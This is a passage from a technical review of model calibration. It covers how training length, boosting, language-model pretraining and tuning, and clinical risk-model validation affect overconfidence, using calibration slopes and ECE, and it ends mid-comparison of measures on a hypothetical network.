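| 180 epochs | 7.2 percentage points |
| Chosen for each run on validation data | 1.9 percentage points |

Most of the advantage at 180 epochs arose because the ordinary network had trained past its best point. Stopping very early would also have been misleading, because at this noise level the ranking of the methods and strengths after 20 epochs was nearly the reverse of the ranking after 180, with a correlation of −0.8.

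The pilot measured classification error, not calibration, but comparing calibration at one fixed training length could mislead in the same way, because which method looks better can depend on the length. In the single-weight example, the classifier trained ordinarily is calibrated after 100 steps, while the one trained with smoothing of 0.2 has a confidence of about 84% and is underconfident by 0.06. After 1,000 steps, the smoothed classifier is calibrated and the ordinary one is overconfident by 0.09.

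The paper's calibration results come from runs of 120 epochs without label noise. On images with added blur, fog and other corruptions, ECE was 0.159 for ordinary training, 0.140 with label smoothing and 0.107 with mixup. The strength of each method was chosen for its ECE on clean validation images. The results don't show how much of the advantage would remain if each method also had its own best training length. A fairer comparison would choose both the length and the strength for each method on validation data, or report results at several lengths.

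### Boosted trees as a possible exception

In 2005, Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana reported that more training could pull scores towards the middle. They studied AdaBoost, which adds small classifiers, often decision trees, one at a time, each trained to focus on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. The final prediction is a weighted vote, and they used each class's share of the vote as its score.

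The first few trees may all predict the same class for an easy example. Later trees are trained with more weight on harder examples, so their votes on the easy one can be closer to chance. This lowers the winning class's share of the votes, even though its total lead keeps growing.

AdaBoost's loss implies a different way to turn votes into probabilities. If F is the weighted sum of the votes, counting a vote for the class as 1 and a vote against it as −1, the matching probability is 1/(1 + exp(−2F)). Suppose every tree has a weight of 0.2, the first five trees all vote for the right class, and 57 of the next 95 do:

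| Trees | Votes for and against | Vote share | Probability from the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 and 0 | 100% | 88% |
| 100 | 62 and 38 | 62% | 99.99% |

The confidence of the same trees therefore falls or rises depending on how the software converts their votes. The vote share is calculated by dividing by the total weight of all the trees, which removes the growth in scale that makes neural networks more confident.

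By default, boosting libraries such as XGBoost and LightGBM minimise log loss on two-class problems and pass the sum of the tree outputs through the logistic function, without dividing by the number of trees. More rounds can therefore raise confidence, much as more training steps do in a neural network.

Suppose a library of this kind fits the single-weight example with a learning rate of 0.1 and no penalties. Each round adds 0.1/p to the size of the logit, where p is the current confidence. Confidence is 82% after 10 rounds, 90% after 16 and 99.7% after 50, so the model goes from underconfident to overconfident. Penalties and limits on tree size can slow or stop the growth in confidence.

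Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana also found that boosting with log loss gave good probabilities with very small trees but poor ones with full-sized trees. Full-sized trees can fit the training data closely within a few rounds, which would let the scores become too extreme. The pull towards the middle therefore comes from AdaBoost's vote shares and doesn't carry over to boosting with log loss.

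## Language models trained for one pass or for many

In most of the experiments so far, networks trained on the same examples many times. Developers of large language models usually begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to continue passages from a huge collection of text and trains on most of it only once. They then fine-tune the model on much smaller data sets, often for several passes. Comparing the two stages can help show how repetition affects confidence, although the stages also differ in data and sometimes in training objective.

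### How a language model acts as a classifier

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Predicting the next token is therefore classification with tens of thousands of classes or more, and the usual definitions of confidence and ECE apply. Pretraining minimises log loss on the actual next token.

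For a multiple-choice question, the prompt lists the options, and the classes are the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D". If the model assigns them probabilities of 0.60, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, which total 0.80, its confidence in option A is 0.60 / 0.80, or 75%.

Calibration is harder to measure on open-ended questions, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different tokens. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. Each group counts as a class, and its share of the answers is its probability. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the model's confidence in that answer is 70%. They call a model semantically calibrated if these confidences match its accuracy.

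### Why a single pass leaves little room to overfit

During a single pass, each batch of text is new to the model, so the loss on a batch before the update is an unbiased estimate of the loss on new text from the same source. The loss also keeps penalizing confident mistakes on new text, which limits overconfidence, as in Carrell and colleagues' run with new images.

The protection is incomplete. Large text collections contain duplicates, so a single pass can still repeat some passages. The protection also applies only to text similar to the training data, and exam questions may look quite different. Some developers also repeat their pretraining data on purpose, as with the diffusion language models mentioned earlier, whose validation loss eventually rose.

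### Why log loss should produce calibrated answers

Pretraining never scores a model on the meaning of a whole answer, so it is not obvious that semantic confidence should be calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues explain why it might be, in three steps:

1. A model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of its confidence would lower its expected log loss. Suppose it is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the loss by 0.6 · log(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 · log(0.4/0.3), or about 0.023 per question.
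2. Pretraining should find any such improvement that the model can easily learn.
3. The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict, before it writes the first token, how likely its own answer is to have each meaning.

They proved the first step in full. For the other two, the available proofs cover only weaker statements.

The third step is needed because a language model produces one token at a time. To change the probability of a whole class of answers by a factor w, relative to all other answers, it has to multiply the probability of each possible next token by

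1 + (w − 1) · g

and then rescale the results to add up to 1. Here g is the probability that the answer will end up in that class if the model chooses this token. Lowering "Paris" from 70% to 60% requires w = 0.64. If the first token "Paris" always leads to that answer, its probability falls by a seventh. If "Rome" never does, its probability rises by a third. The probability of "It's" stays the same if 70% of the answers that begin with it go on to name Paris. The model needs to predict what it will answer, but it doesn't need to know whether the answer is correct.

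The argument predicts that models with only pretraining, called base models, should be calibrated when they answer directly. It gives no reason to expect calibration in two other cases:

- after reinforcement learning or similar training, because the objective is no longer log loss
- when the model reasons step by step before answering, because it often can't predict its final answer at the start

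Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and four sets of mathematics and trivia questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Many models with further training were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

Base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on the mathematics questions. On simple school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 attempts gave other answers. If 30 attempts give the right answer, confidence is only 60%. This underconfidence comes from how the model reaches its answers, so it is not evidence of too little training.

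The first step of the argument concerns the loss on new questions. Training on log loss therefore supports calibration only while the training loss is a good guide to the loss on new questions, as it is when the model trains for a single pass.

### Calibration during pretraining

*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) follows a language model through a single pretraining run, starting before it had learned much. The model has 1.4 billion parameters and belongs to Pythia, a family whose developers published many intermediate versions of each model. Zhu, Xu and colleagues tested versions from step 256 to step 143,000 on three tasks: predicting the next token in ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in Wikipedia text, and answering questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects.

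| Task | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | Improved early and kept rising | Fell early, then stayed low |
| First token of a name | Almost zero before step 1,000, then improved | Very poor before step 1,000, then improved |
| MMLU questions | Barely rose above chance | Fell, but rose at the last checkpoint |

On ordinary text, the model was well calibrated long before it stopped improving, so an underfitted language model isn't necessarily underconfident. For example, if "the" makes up 5% of all tokens, a model that always predicts "the" with 5% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

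The same example suggests why names were an exception. "The" rarely begins a name, so on names alone the model would be 5% confident and almost never right. Zhu and colleagues instead attribute the early failure to weights that were still close to random. Whatever the cause, the model was overconfident on names early in training, because its accuracy was near zero at every confidence level.

On MMLU, accuracy hardly changed, so most of the fall in ECE must have come from changes in confidence. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the rise at the last checkpoint might be a sign of overfitting, but the evidence is thin, because it comes from one checkpoint of one model, on questions the model could barely answer. ECE stayed low on ordinary text, where overfitting to the pretraining data should be easier to see.

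Nakkiran and colleagues later compared finished base models and found no correlation between calibration and accuracy when the models answered directly. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. These results don't show when calibration appears during training, but they agree with the Pythia result that a weak language model can have reliable confidence scores.

### Confidence rises during fine-tuning

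Fine-tuning usually has far less data than pretraining, so it more often repeats the data. He, Chen and Zhu (2023) studied RoBERTa, which is pretrained to fill in hidden words, in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*. Its ECE on that task was about 4% on Wikipedia text. They then fine-tuned it to judge whether two questions have the same meaning.

As training went on, mean confidence rose on new question pairs, on pairs of Twitter posts, and on Wikipedia text unrelated to the task. On the Wikipedia text it approached 100% after three epochs, although neither label made sense there. Yangyi Chen and colleagues, also in 2023, reported that confidence kept rising during fine-tuning whether or not the predictions were correct. The gradient of log loss would produce this pattern if the growth in logits affected all inputs, not only those the model classifies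 correctly.

The same pattern appears in newer and larger models. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned two models with 8 billion parameters on SciQ, a set of four-choice science questions, and compared an early checkpoint with a late one:

| Model | Checkpoint | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Early | 93.0% | 2.82% |
| Llama3-8B | Late | 93.4% | 6.33% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Early | 95.3% | 2.37% |
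| Qwen3-8B-Base | Late | 96.7% | 3.14% |

For Llama3-8B, ECE more than doubled while accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points. ECE rose less for Qwen3-8B-Base. If the late models were overconfident in every bin, their mean confidence was 99.7% for Llama3-8B and 99.8% for Qwen3-8B-Base. In that case, Qwen3-8B-Base had the lower ECE because it made fewer mistakes, not because it was less confident.

The SciQ result is closer to overfitting in the strict sense than most results on fine-tuned language models, because the training and test questions came from the same source. However, Xie and colleagues compared numbers of fine-tuning steps, not numbers of passes. On two other sets of science questions, their method worked best when its reference for good calibration was the model before fine-tuning. Calibration may therefore start to worsen before the model has seen any question twice.

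Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B to follow instructions, making one to three passes over either Alpaca, a data set written mostly by a language model, or OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote. They cut the two data sets to the same size. In almost all settings, ECE got worse with more passes, while accuracy stayed roughly stable.

After one epoch of fine-tuning on OpenAssistant, the model's ECE on MMLU was better than before fine-tuning, but it quickly got worse with more epochs. The objective and the data stayed the same, so the reversal depended on the extra training. When Zhu and colleagues used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, ECE often changed by only about 0.001 as the epochs increased.

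But this is not clear evidence of overfitting, because none of the three test tasks used new examples from the fine-tuning data. The model could have become worse calibrated on Wikipedia text or exam questions just because fine-tuning moved it away from what it had learned in pretraining.

### Repeating facts that appear only once

A more recent experiment varied both the number of passes and how often facts appeared in the training data. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to propose a material's chemical formula from its elements, its properties and a partial description of its crystal structure.

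They built training sets with different monofact rates. A monofact is a fact that appears exactly once in the training data, and the monofact rate is the share of examples that are monofacts. In this task, each set of chemical elements counted as one fact, so water and hydrogen peroxide were the same fact because both contain only hydrogen and oxygen. A training set of four examples, one with iron and oxygen and three with silicon and oxygen, has a monofact rate of 25%.

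The rate also indicates how much the training data leaves out. When many items in a sample appear only once, the next item is likely to be one the sample doesn't contain. Uzunoglu and colleagues argue that a well-calibrated model should then give more probability to answers it has never seen, including new discoveries and false statements.

Uzunoglu and colleagues first trained the model for one epoch on 10,000 examples, then for one, three or five epochs on another 4,000. To measure confidence, they drew 16 answers per test question and counted how often each formula appeared.

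| Second-stage training | ECE as the monofact rate rises | Correct new formulas as the monofact rate rises |
|---|---|---|
| One epoch | Nearly flat | Increase |
| Three or five epochs | Rises | Roughly flat |

After one epoch, the model identified 21% of test materials in at least one of 16 attempts when the monofact rate was zero, and 28% when the rate was 100%. More epochs increased this share when the monofact rate was low, but one epoch worked best when it was high. The harm from repetition therefore depends on the data as well as the number of passes.

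One possible reason is that the model has only one example of each monofact, so further passes can make it more certain of one formula without showing it any alternatives.

The experiment is limited as evidence about overconfidence because Uzunoglu and colleagues report ECE but not whether confidence was too high or too low, and because most test materials contained combinations of elements that were absent from the training data. Five epochs also involve five times as many updates as one, so the effect of repetition is mixed with that of longer training. A comparison with a single pass through 20,000 different examples would separate the two effects.

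### Overconfidence after instruction tuning

Most people use language models that have had instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, and often reinforcement learning as well. These models are usually more accurate than their base versions but worse calibrated. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared the base and tuned versions of six models on MMLU. They tested the tuned versions with and without the chat template, the formatting that marks who is speaking.

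| Model | Base: accuracy | Base: ECE | Tuned, no template: ECE | Tuned, with template: accuracy | Tuned, with template: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.8% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 69.1% | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 79.3% | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 67.7% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 73.0% | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 83.2% | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 58.1% | 0.421 |
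| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 74.5% | 0.245 |

Tuning raised ECE by 0.13 on average, and the template added another 0.03. The template changes only the prompt, so the additional 0.03 does not come from training.

The calibration values published by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues fit a calculation on the chosen answer alone, although the paper describes the measures as covering all four options. The Brier score for Gemma 3 (4B) with the template is 0.416, which is too high for an average over four options at 58% accuracy. If the measures cover only the chosen answer, this model was almost certain of nearly every answer, and its ECE was about as large as its error rate.

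Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, found the same contrast in reliability diagrams of four base models and their tuned versions. A tuned Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters had an average ECE of 23.7% over the 57 MMLU subjects.

### A different objective as the cause

These comparisons don't show that overfitting caused the overconfidence, because tuning can also change what the model learns to optimise. Suppose that answer A is right 70% of the time on a certain kind of question, and answer B the other 30%. Log loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 70%. If the model instead receives a reward of 1 for each right answer, and gives A a probability of p, its average reward is

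0.7p + 0.3(1 − p)

This is highest at p = 1. Maximising the reward therefore makes the model overconfident even with an unlimited supply of new questions.

In practice, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a penalty of strength β, the best odds of A over B are

(starting odds) · exp((0.7 − 0.3) / β)

If the starting model gives A a probability of 70%, the optimum is 78% for β = 1 and 99% for β = 0.1. Like weight decay, the penalty can limit overconfidence, but that limit need not match the model's accuracy.

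Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether the training objective affects calibration by comparing three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model after direct preference optimisation (DPO). Supervised fine-tuning uses log loss on example responses. DPO trains a model to favour the better of two responses and does not use log loss on correct answers. The DPO version was much worse calibrated than the other two. This fits the explanation based on objectives, but DPO also added training on different data, and the comparison did not vary the number of passes.

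A change of objective cannot be the whole explanation, because calibration can get worse even when the objective remains log loss. This happened in Zhu and colleagues' instruction tuning and in Xie and colleagues' runs on science questions. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) also found that supervised fine-tuning made several language models overconfident on MMLU. Label smoothing reduced the calibration error with little effect on accuracy, but it helped less in smaller models.

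Reinforcement learning doesn't always make calibration worse. Zhu and colleagues applied it for three epochs to a model already trained on Alpaca, and ECE did not increase significantly. This was a weak test, because the model was already poorly calibrated and they trained only a small set of added weights.

In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Olmo2, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of tuning. Every kind of tuning they examined worsened calibration on trivia questions. This seems to conflict with the Mistral comparison, where the model with supervised fine-tuning stayed fairly well calibrated, but the two studies measured confidence differently. Tan and colleagues averaged the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. If a response has five predictable tokens with a probability of 99% and one decisive token with a probability of 40%, the average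 is 89%. Tuning that makes the wording more predictable can therefore raise this measure without making the model more certain of the answer.

### A change of data as the cause

Huang and colleagues propose a third cause. The examples used for instruction tuning differ from the exam questions used to test calibration, and fine-tuning can make a model's internal features less varied. The paper uses a theoretical bound from earlier work that links less varied features to a larger possible calibration error on unfamiliar data.

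He and colleagues observed something similar in RoBERTa. After fine-tuning, its internal representations of text from different sources were much harder to tell apart, so it had less information for recognising unfamiliar inputs. Methods that preserved more of what the model had learned in pretraining improved calibration, especially on data from a different source. LoRA is one such method, which may be why it limited the damage in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. But LoRA also restricts how closely a model can fit repeated examples, so its success doesn't show whether the damage came from losing what was learned in pretraining or from fitting those examples too closely.

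### An experiment that would separate the causes

To separate the effects of overfitting from those of a change in objective, researchers could start four runs from the same base model. Two would train with log loss on the correct option of multiple-choice questions, and two with a reward for choosing that option. For each objective, one run would see, for example, 50,000 questions once each, and the other would see 5,000 of those questions ten times each. All four would have the same number of updates, prompt format and learning-rate schedule.

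Each explanation, if it were the only cause, predicts a different pattern of overconfidence on new questions from the same source:

| Explanation | Log loss, new questions | Log loss, repeated questions | Reward, new questions | Reward, repeated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Different objective | No | No | Yes | Yes |

If both causes matter, the run trained with a reward on repeated questions should be the most overconfident. A second test set from a different source would check for the effect of changed data. If that effect dominates, even the run trained with log loss on new questions should become overconfident on the second set while staying calibrated on the first.

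The questions would have to be hard enough for the model to keep making mistakes, because a model that answers everything correctly cannot be overconfident. Researchers would also need to compare checkpoints with similar accuracy, since the model may learn at different speeds under the two objectives. They would need to report the signed gap as well as ECE.

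## Evidence from medical risk models tested on new patients

Many of the training experiments report only ECE, which doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low. For decades, medical statisticians have used a signed measure, usually the calibration slope, which shows whether predicted risks are too extreme or too moderate. They often fit a model to a few hundred patients, and doctors elsewhere may then use its predictions to decide whom to treat. *Calibration* (2019) argues that poorly calibrated predictions can lead to harmful decisions.

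### The calibration slope

A risk model gives each patient a probability p̂ of an event, such as death in hospital. To test the model on new patients, a statistician fits a logistic regression whose only predictor is the model's own log-odds:

log-odds of the event = a + b · log(p̂ / (1 − p̂))

The coefficient b is the calibration slope, the inverse of the correcting temperature in the Gaussian model. If b is below 1, the predicted risks vary too much, so low risks are too low and high risks are too high. If b is above 1, they vary too little. A second regression with b fixed at 1 gives the calibration-in-the-large, which is positive when the predicted risks are too low on average and negative when they are too high.

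When the event is rare, a model with a calibration slope below 1 can be overconfident for some patients and underconfident for others. Suppose a model has a slope of 0.5 and is correct when it predicts a 10% risk of death. When it predicts a 2% risk, the true risk is 4.5%, so it is overconfident that these patients will survive. When it predicts a 30% risk, the true risk is 18%, so it is underconfident, predicting survival with 70% confidence when 82% of these patients survive.

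### Why the slope is 1 on the training data

Unpenalised logistic regression has a slope of exactly 1 on the patients used to fit it. Its log-odds are a weighted sum of the predictors, β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ. Putting this sum into the formula for the slope gives

(a + bβ₀) + bβ₁x₁ + … + bβₚxₚ

Estimating the calibration intercept a and slope b on the training data means fitting another logistic regression on the same predictors. The original fit already has the lowest log loss of all such regressions on these patients, so the best values are a = 0 and b = 1. A slope of 1 on the training data is therefore not evidence of good calibration.

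A penalised model usually has a slope above 1 on its training data, because the penalty keeps the coefficients smaller than the best-fitting ones. For example, *Development and internal validation of a nomogram for predicting lymph node metastasis* reports a slope of 1.071 for a penalised model of thyroid cancer on its training data, and 0.961 after a correction for overfitting.

### Bootstrap correction in a stroke registry

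Researchers often have no new patients when they develop a model, so they imitate new samples by resampling the old one. The bootstrap correction has four steps:

1. Fit the model to all n patients and calculate its slope on them.
2. Draw n patients at random from the same data, with replacement. Some patients appear several times, and about 37% don't appear at all.
3. Fit the model again to this sample. Calculate the new model's slope on the sample and on the original patients. The difference between these slopes is the optimism.
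4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and subtract the average optimism from the slope in step 1.

Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical correlates, procedural benchmarks, and reperfusion–outcome dissociation after mechanical thrombectomy*, used 2,000 resamples to correct two logistic regressions. The models predicted whether stroke patients at one Chinese hospital would be living independently 90 days after doctors removed a clot from a brain artery. The C-statistic in the table is the probability that a patient with this outcome gets a higher score than a patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

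| Predictors | Patients | Coefficients | Slope, before and after correction | C-statistic, before and after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient characteristics and earlier treatment | 204 | 12 | 1.00 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.60 |
| The same, plus treatment times and number of attempts | 165 | 15 | 1.00 → 0.47 | 0.70 → 0.60 |

Stroke severity alone had a corrected C-statistic of 0.59. Adding the other predictors barely helped to separate the patients, yet the larger models' predictions were far too extreme. In the terms of the Gaussian model, the norm of these larger models was about twice their skill.

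Every resampled patient came from the same registry, so a change of population cannot explain the low slopes, which are clear evidence of overfitting. The model with more coefficients per patient also had the lower slope, as the theory of Bai and colleagues would predict.

### Shrinkage

The usual remedy for a slope below 1 is shrinkage, which multiplies every coefficient except the intercept by a number between 0 and 1. The slope from internal validation can serve as this number, according to *Adaptive sample size determination for the development of clinical prediction models*. The statistician then refits the intercept so that the average predicted risk matches the observed event rate. Shrinking the smaller stroke model by 0.56 would lower a predicted 80% chance of independence to about 70%. The patients would keep the same ranking, so the C-statistic would not change.

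A formula from 1990 by van Houwelingen and Le Cessie estimates the shrinkage factor without resampling:

(χ² − p) / χ²

Here p is the number of coefficients, and χ² is twice the improvement in log-likelihood over a model with no predictors. Predictors that are pure noise produce a χ² of about p on average, so the formula estimates what fraction of the apparent fit is real. With 10 coefficients and a χ² of 62.5, the factor is 0.84. *Non-invasive radiogenomic mapping of the SMARCAL1-driven ferroptotic niche* applied a factor of 0.84 to a lung cancer score and reports that this improved the score's slope in other groups of patients.

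Penalised methods such as ridge regression and the lasso shrink the coefficients during fitting, but they can shrink them too much. In simulations for *Penalized Regression Methods With Modified Cross‐Validation and Bootstrap Tuning Produce Better Prediction Models*, unpenalised regression overfitted the smallest samples. Standard ridge and lasso tended to shrink the coefficients too much, especially in those samples. In *Alternatives to default shrinkage methods can improve prediction accuracy, calibration, and coverage*, ridge regression brought calibration slopes closer to 1 on average, but with 100 patients the slopes varied widely from sample to sample.

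Shrinkage can be unreliable because the strength of the penalty is estimated from the same data as the model, as Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021) stress in *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models*. It is therefore least reliable in small samples, where overfitting is worst.

### COVID-19 models in nine countries

Tests on patients from other places come closer to real use. In *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission in patients with COVID-19*, Damen, Arshi and colleagues (2024) tested published models on 11,338 hospital patients from nine low- and middle-income countries. They could test only four of the 144 eligible models, because most of the others needed measurements that these hospitals rarely recorded. Three of the four predict death in hospital, and the fourth, by Zhou and colleagues, predicts admission to intensive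 care.

| Model | Events in development data | Predictors | Slope (95% confidence interval) | 95% prediction interval | Observed / expected events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berzuini | 110 | 4 | 0.85 (0.68 to 1.02) | 0.45 to 1.25 | 0.74 |
| Zhang | 30 | 12 | 0.79 (0.64 to 0.95) | 0.37 to 1.22 | 4.36 |
| Wang | 19 | 3 | 0.55 (0.46 to 0.64) | 0.32 to 0.78 | 1.32 |
| Zhou | 68 | 6 | 0.37 (0.31 to 0.43) | 0.24 to 0.51 | 0.69 |

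The confidence interval describes the average slope across the countries, and the prediction interval gives the likely range for a new, similar country. All four averages are below 1, which Damen and colleagues describe as consistent with overfitting. For the Wang and Zhou models, even the prediction interval excludes 1. The other two models might have a slope above 1 in some countries.

Overfitting alone doesn't explain the order of the slopes. The Zhang model had only 2.5 events per predictor in its development data, so it should have overfitted most, but its slope was the second highest. The Zhou model had 11 events per predictor but the lowest slope. Its outcome may have meant something different in the new hospitals, because admission to intensive care depends on whether a hospital has an intensive care unit. Damen and colleagues could not tell which hospitals had one. Data on these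 admissions were also missing for 52% of patients.

The evidence of overfitting is stronger for the Wang model, which was based on only 19 deaths. Its slope was also low, at 0.50, in a separate pooled analysis of 46,914 patients from 18 middle- and high-income countries. Finding a similar error in such different places suggests that the problem lies in the model itself.

### Slopes above 1

Some researchers treat a calibration slope above 1 as a sign of underfitting. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), for instance, call such a model "under-fitted" in *Comparing predictions among competing risks models with rare events*. But excess shrinkage or a change in the patient population can also raise the slope.

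Sun, Gu and colleagues (2026) report some especially high slopes in *Prediction of vancomycin-resistant phenotype in ICU-onset sterile-site Enterococcus-positive cultures*. They developed five models on 552 admissions to intensive care and tested them on 259 admissions from later years. The models predict whether bacteria from a patient will resist the antibiotic vancomycin. A penalised logistic regression had a slope of 0.91, but three models built from decision trees had slopes well above 1:

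| Model | Slope on later patients | Slope after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 1.41 | 0.94 |
| CatBoost | 1.46 | 1.01 |
| XGBoost | 2.41 | 1.02 |

Sun and colleagues fitted the Platt scaling only on the development patients, using predictions for each patient from models that had not trained on that patient. This correction also worked on the later patients, so the scores must already have been too moderate on the development patients, and the change of patients is not the main cause of the miscalibration.

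These models separated the patients at least as well as the logistic regression did, as measured by the C-statistic. Sun and colleagues also used the C-statistic to choose each model's settings, but it depends only on how the scores rank patients, not on whether the scores have the right spread. In a boosted model such as XGBoost, a strong penalty or too few rounds of training can keep the scores close to the average even when the ranking is already good. A random forest averages the outputs of many trees, which also pulls scores towards the middle. The slope cannot distinguish between these causes.

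Kodama, Ohnuma and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Identifying Mild Cognitive Impairment from Routinely Collected Physical, Functional and Psychosocial Measures*. They split 2,650 older Japanese adults at random into training and test groups, and again tuned the models by C-statistic. A lasso regression and an XGBoost model both had a calibration slope of 1.584. Because the split was random, a difference in population is an unlikely explanation. Excess shrinkage is a plausible one, at least for the lasso. Identical slopes are surprising for two such different models, so the exact figure deserves caution.

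A calibration slope above 1 can also arise because the new patients differ from those used to fit the model. In *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2014) fitted a logistic regression to 1,295 primary-care patients to estimate the probability of a blood clot in the leg. The slope was 0.90 and 0.88 in two other primary-care groups, but 1.12 in secondary-care patients. The coefficients were the same in every test, so the model cannot have been overfitted for one group and underfitted for another. When the researchers refitted the model to the secondary-care patients, two of the strongest predictors, a blood test and a swollen calf, had larger coefficients.

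### What the slope leaves out

Stevens and Poppe (2019), in *Validation of clinical prediction models*, argue that the calibration slope does not by itself measure calibration. Adding a constant to every predicted log-odds changes every predicted risk but leaves the slope the same. Stevens and Poppe trace the slope to a 1958 paper by David Cox, who called it a measure of "spread".

A calibration slope near 1 does not rule out predictions that are all too high. For example, an equation that predicts the difference between a patient's blood pressure at the clinic and at home had a slope of 1.015 on one set of patients. Adding 30 mm Hg to every prediction made the equation overestimate the difference for every patient, by between 4 and 60 mm Hg, but the slope was still 1.015.

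In *Nonparametric Assessment of the Calibration of Individualized Treatment Effects*, Sadatsafavi, Hoogland and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the true log-odds are −1 + X and the model's are −1.2 + X. The slope is 1, but the model underestimates every risk. At X = 0, it predicts 23% when the true risk is 27%. Such errors can be large in practice. The Zhang model for COVID-19 had one of the better slopes, 0.79, but more than four times as many patients died as it predicted.

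Many researchers overlook that the calibration slope alone does not measure average error. Stevens and Poppe found 40 medical papers from 2016 and 2017 that used the term "calibration slope". After excluding seven papers about methods, they found that 25 of the remaining 33 interpreted the slope as a measure of calibration, and 17 of the 33 used no other measure of calibration. They recommend always reporting the slope with the intercept or another measure of average error.

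Despite their objection, the slope can still be useful for studying overfitting, which mainly affects the spread of the predictions. But they also found that the slope depends heavily on the patients. Across 12 sets of patients with suspected leg clots, it correlated at 0.95 with the C-statistic and only 0.02 with the ratio of expected to observed events. The Gaussian model suggests why. In that model, the slope is skill divided by norm, so it falls if a model's scores keep the same spread but separate the new patients less well.

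### Telling overfitting from a change of patients

A calibration slope below 1 in a new population can arise without overfitting. Suppose a model has a single predictor with a coefficient of 1, estimated precisely from millions of patients. If the same predictor has a coefficient of 0.5 in another country, the slope there is 0.5. A different mix of patients, such as more who are old or severely ill, does not change the slope if the model is correct and the predictors have the same effects.

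Internal validation helps separate the two causes because it estimates the slope for new patients from the original population. If the bootstrap-corrected slope is 0.60 and the slope in another country is also about 0.60, overfitting is enough to explain the error. If the corrected slope is 0.95 and the slope abroad is 0.60, most of the error probably comes from differences between the populations. The correction has to repeat every step that used the data, including the choice of predictors and penalties, or it will miss some of the overfitting. This comparison isn't possible for the four COVID-19 models because the development results that Damen and colleagues list include no corrected slopes.

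Debray and colleagues also suggest measuring how much the populations differ. They fit a second model to predict which group a patient belongs to, and calculate its C-statistic. For one of the primary-care groups this was only 0.56, so those patients closely resembled the original ones. Testing on them therefore mainly checked whether the model's performance was reproducible. The C-statistic was 0.68 for the secondary-care patients, who differed more from the original ones.

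This check doesn't always settle the question. *The MAGENTA Model for Individual Prediction of In-Hospital Mortality in Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease With Acute Exacerbation* reports a slope of 0.536 for a lung disease model on patients from a later period. The C-statistic for distinguishing patients from the two periods was 0.65, which indicates a moderate difference and is consistent with both explanations.

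### Sample size instead of training length

The medical studies add tests on real patients and a measure that distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence, but they do not vary the length of training. Logistic regression normally runs to convergence, so the amount of overfitting depends mainly on the number of patients, the number of coefficients and the penalty. The low slopes in the stroke registry are therefore evidence about fitting too many coefficients to too few patients, not about training for too many epochs.

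Boosted trees could allow a more direct test because they train in rounds. Researchers could calculate the calibration slope after every few rounds on held-out patients from the same hospital, keeping the learning rate and penalties fixed. If short training leaves scores too moderate and long training makes them too extreme, the slope should start above 1 and end below it.

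## How the choice of measure changes the diagnosis

The calibration slope can miss an error that makes every prediction too high, and the measures used for neural networks can be misleading in other ways. The hypothetical ten-class network below shows how much those measures can disagree. At each checkpoint, the network gives every prediction the same confidence, splits the remaining probability evenly among the other nine classes, and spreads its mistakes evenly across all classes.

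| Checkpoint | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Signed gap | ECE | Class-wise ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| Short training | 70% | 50% | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 1.35 | 0.54 |
| Longer training | 85% | 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Very long training | 88% | 99% | +0.11 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.24 |

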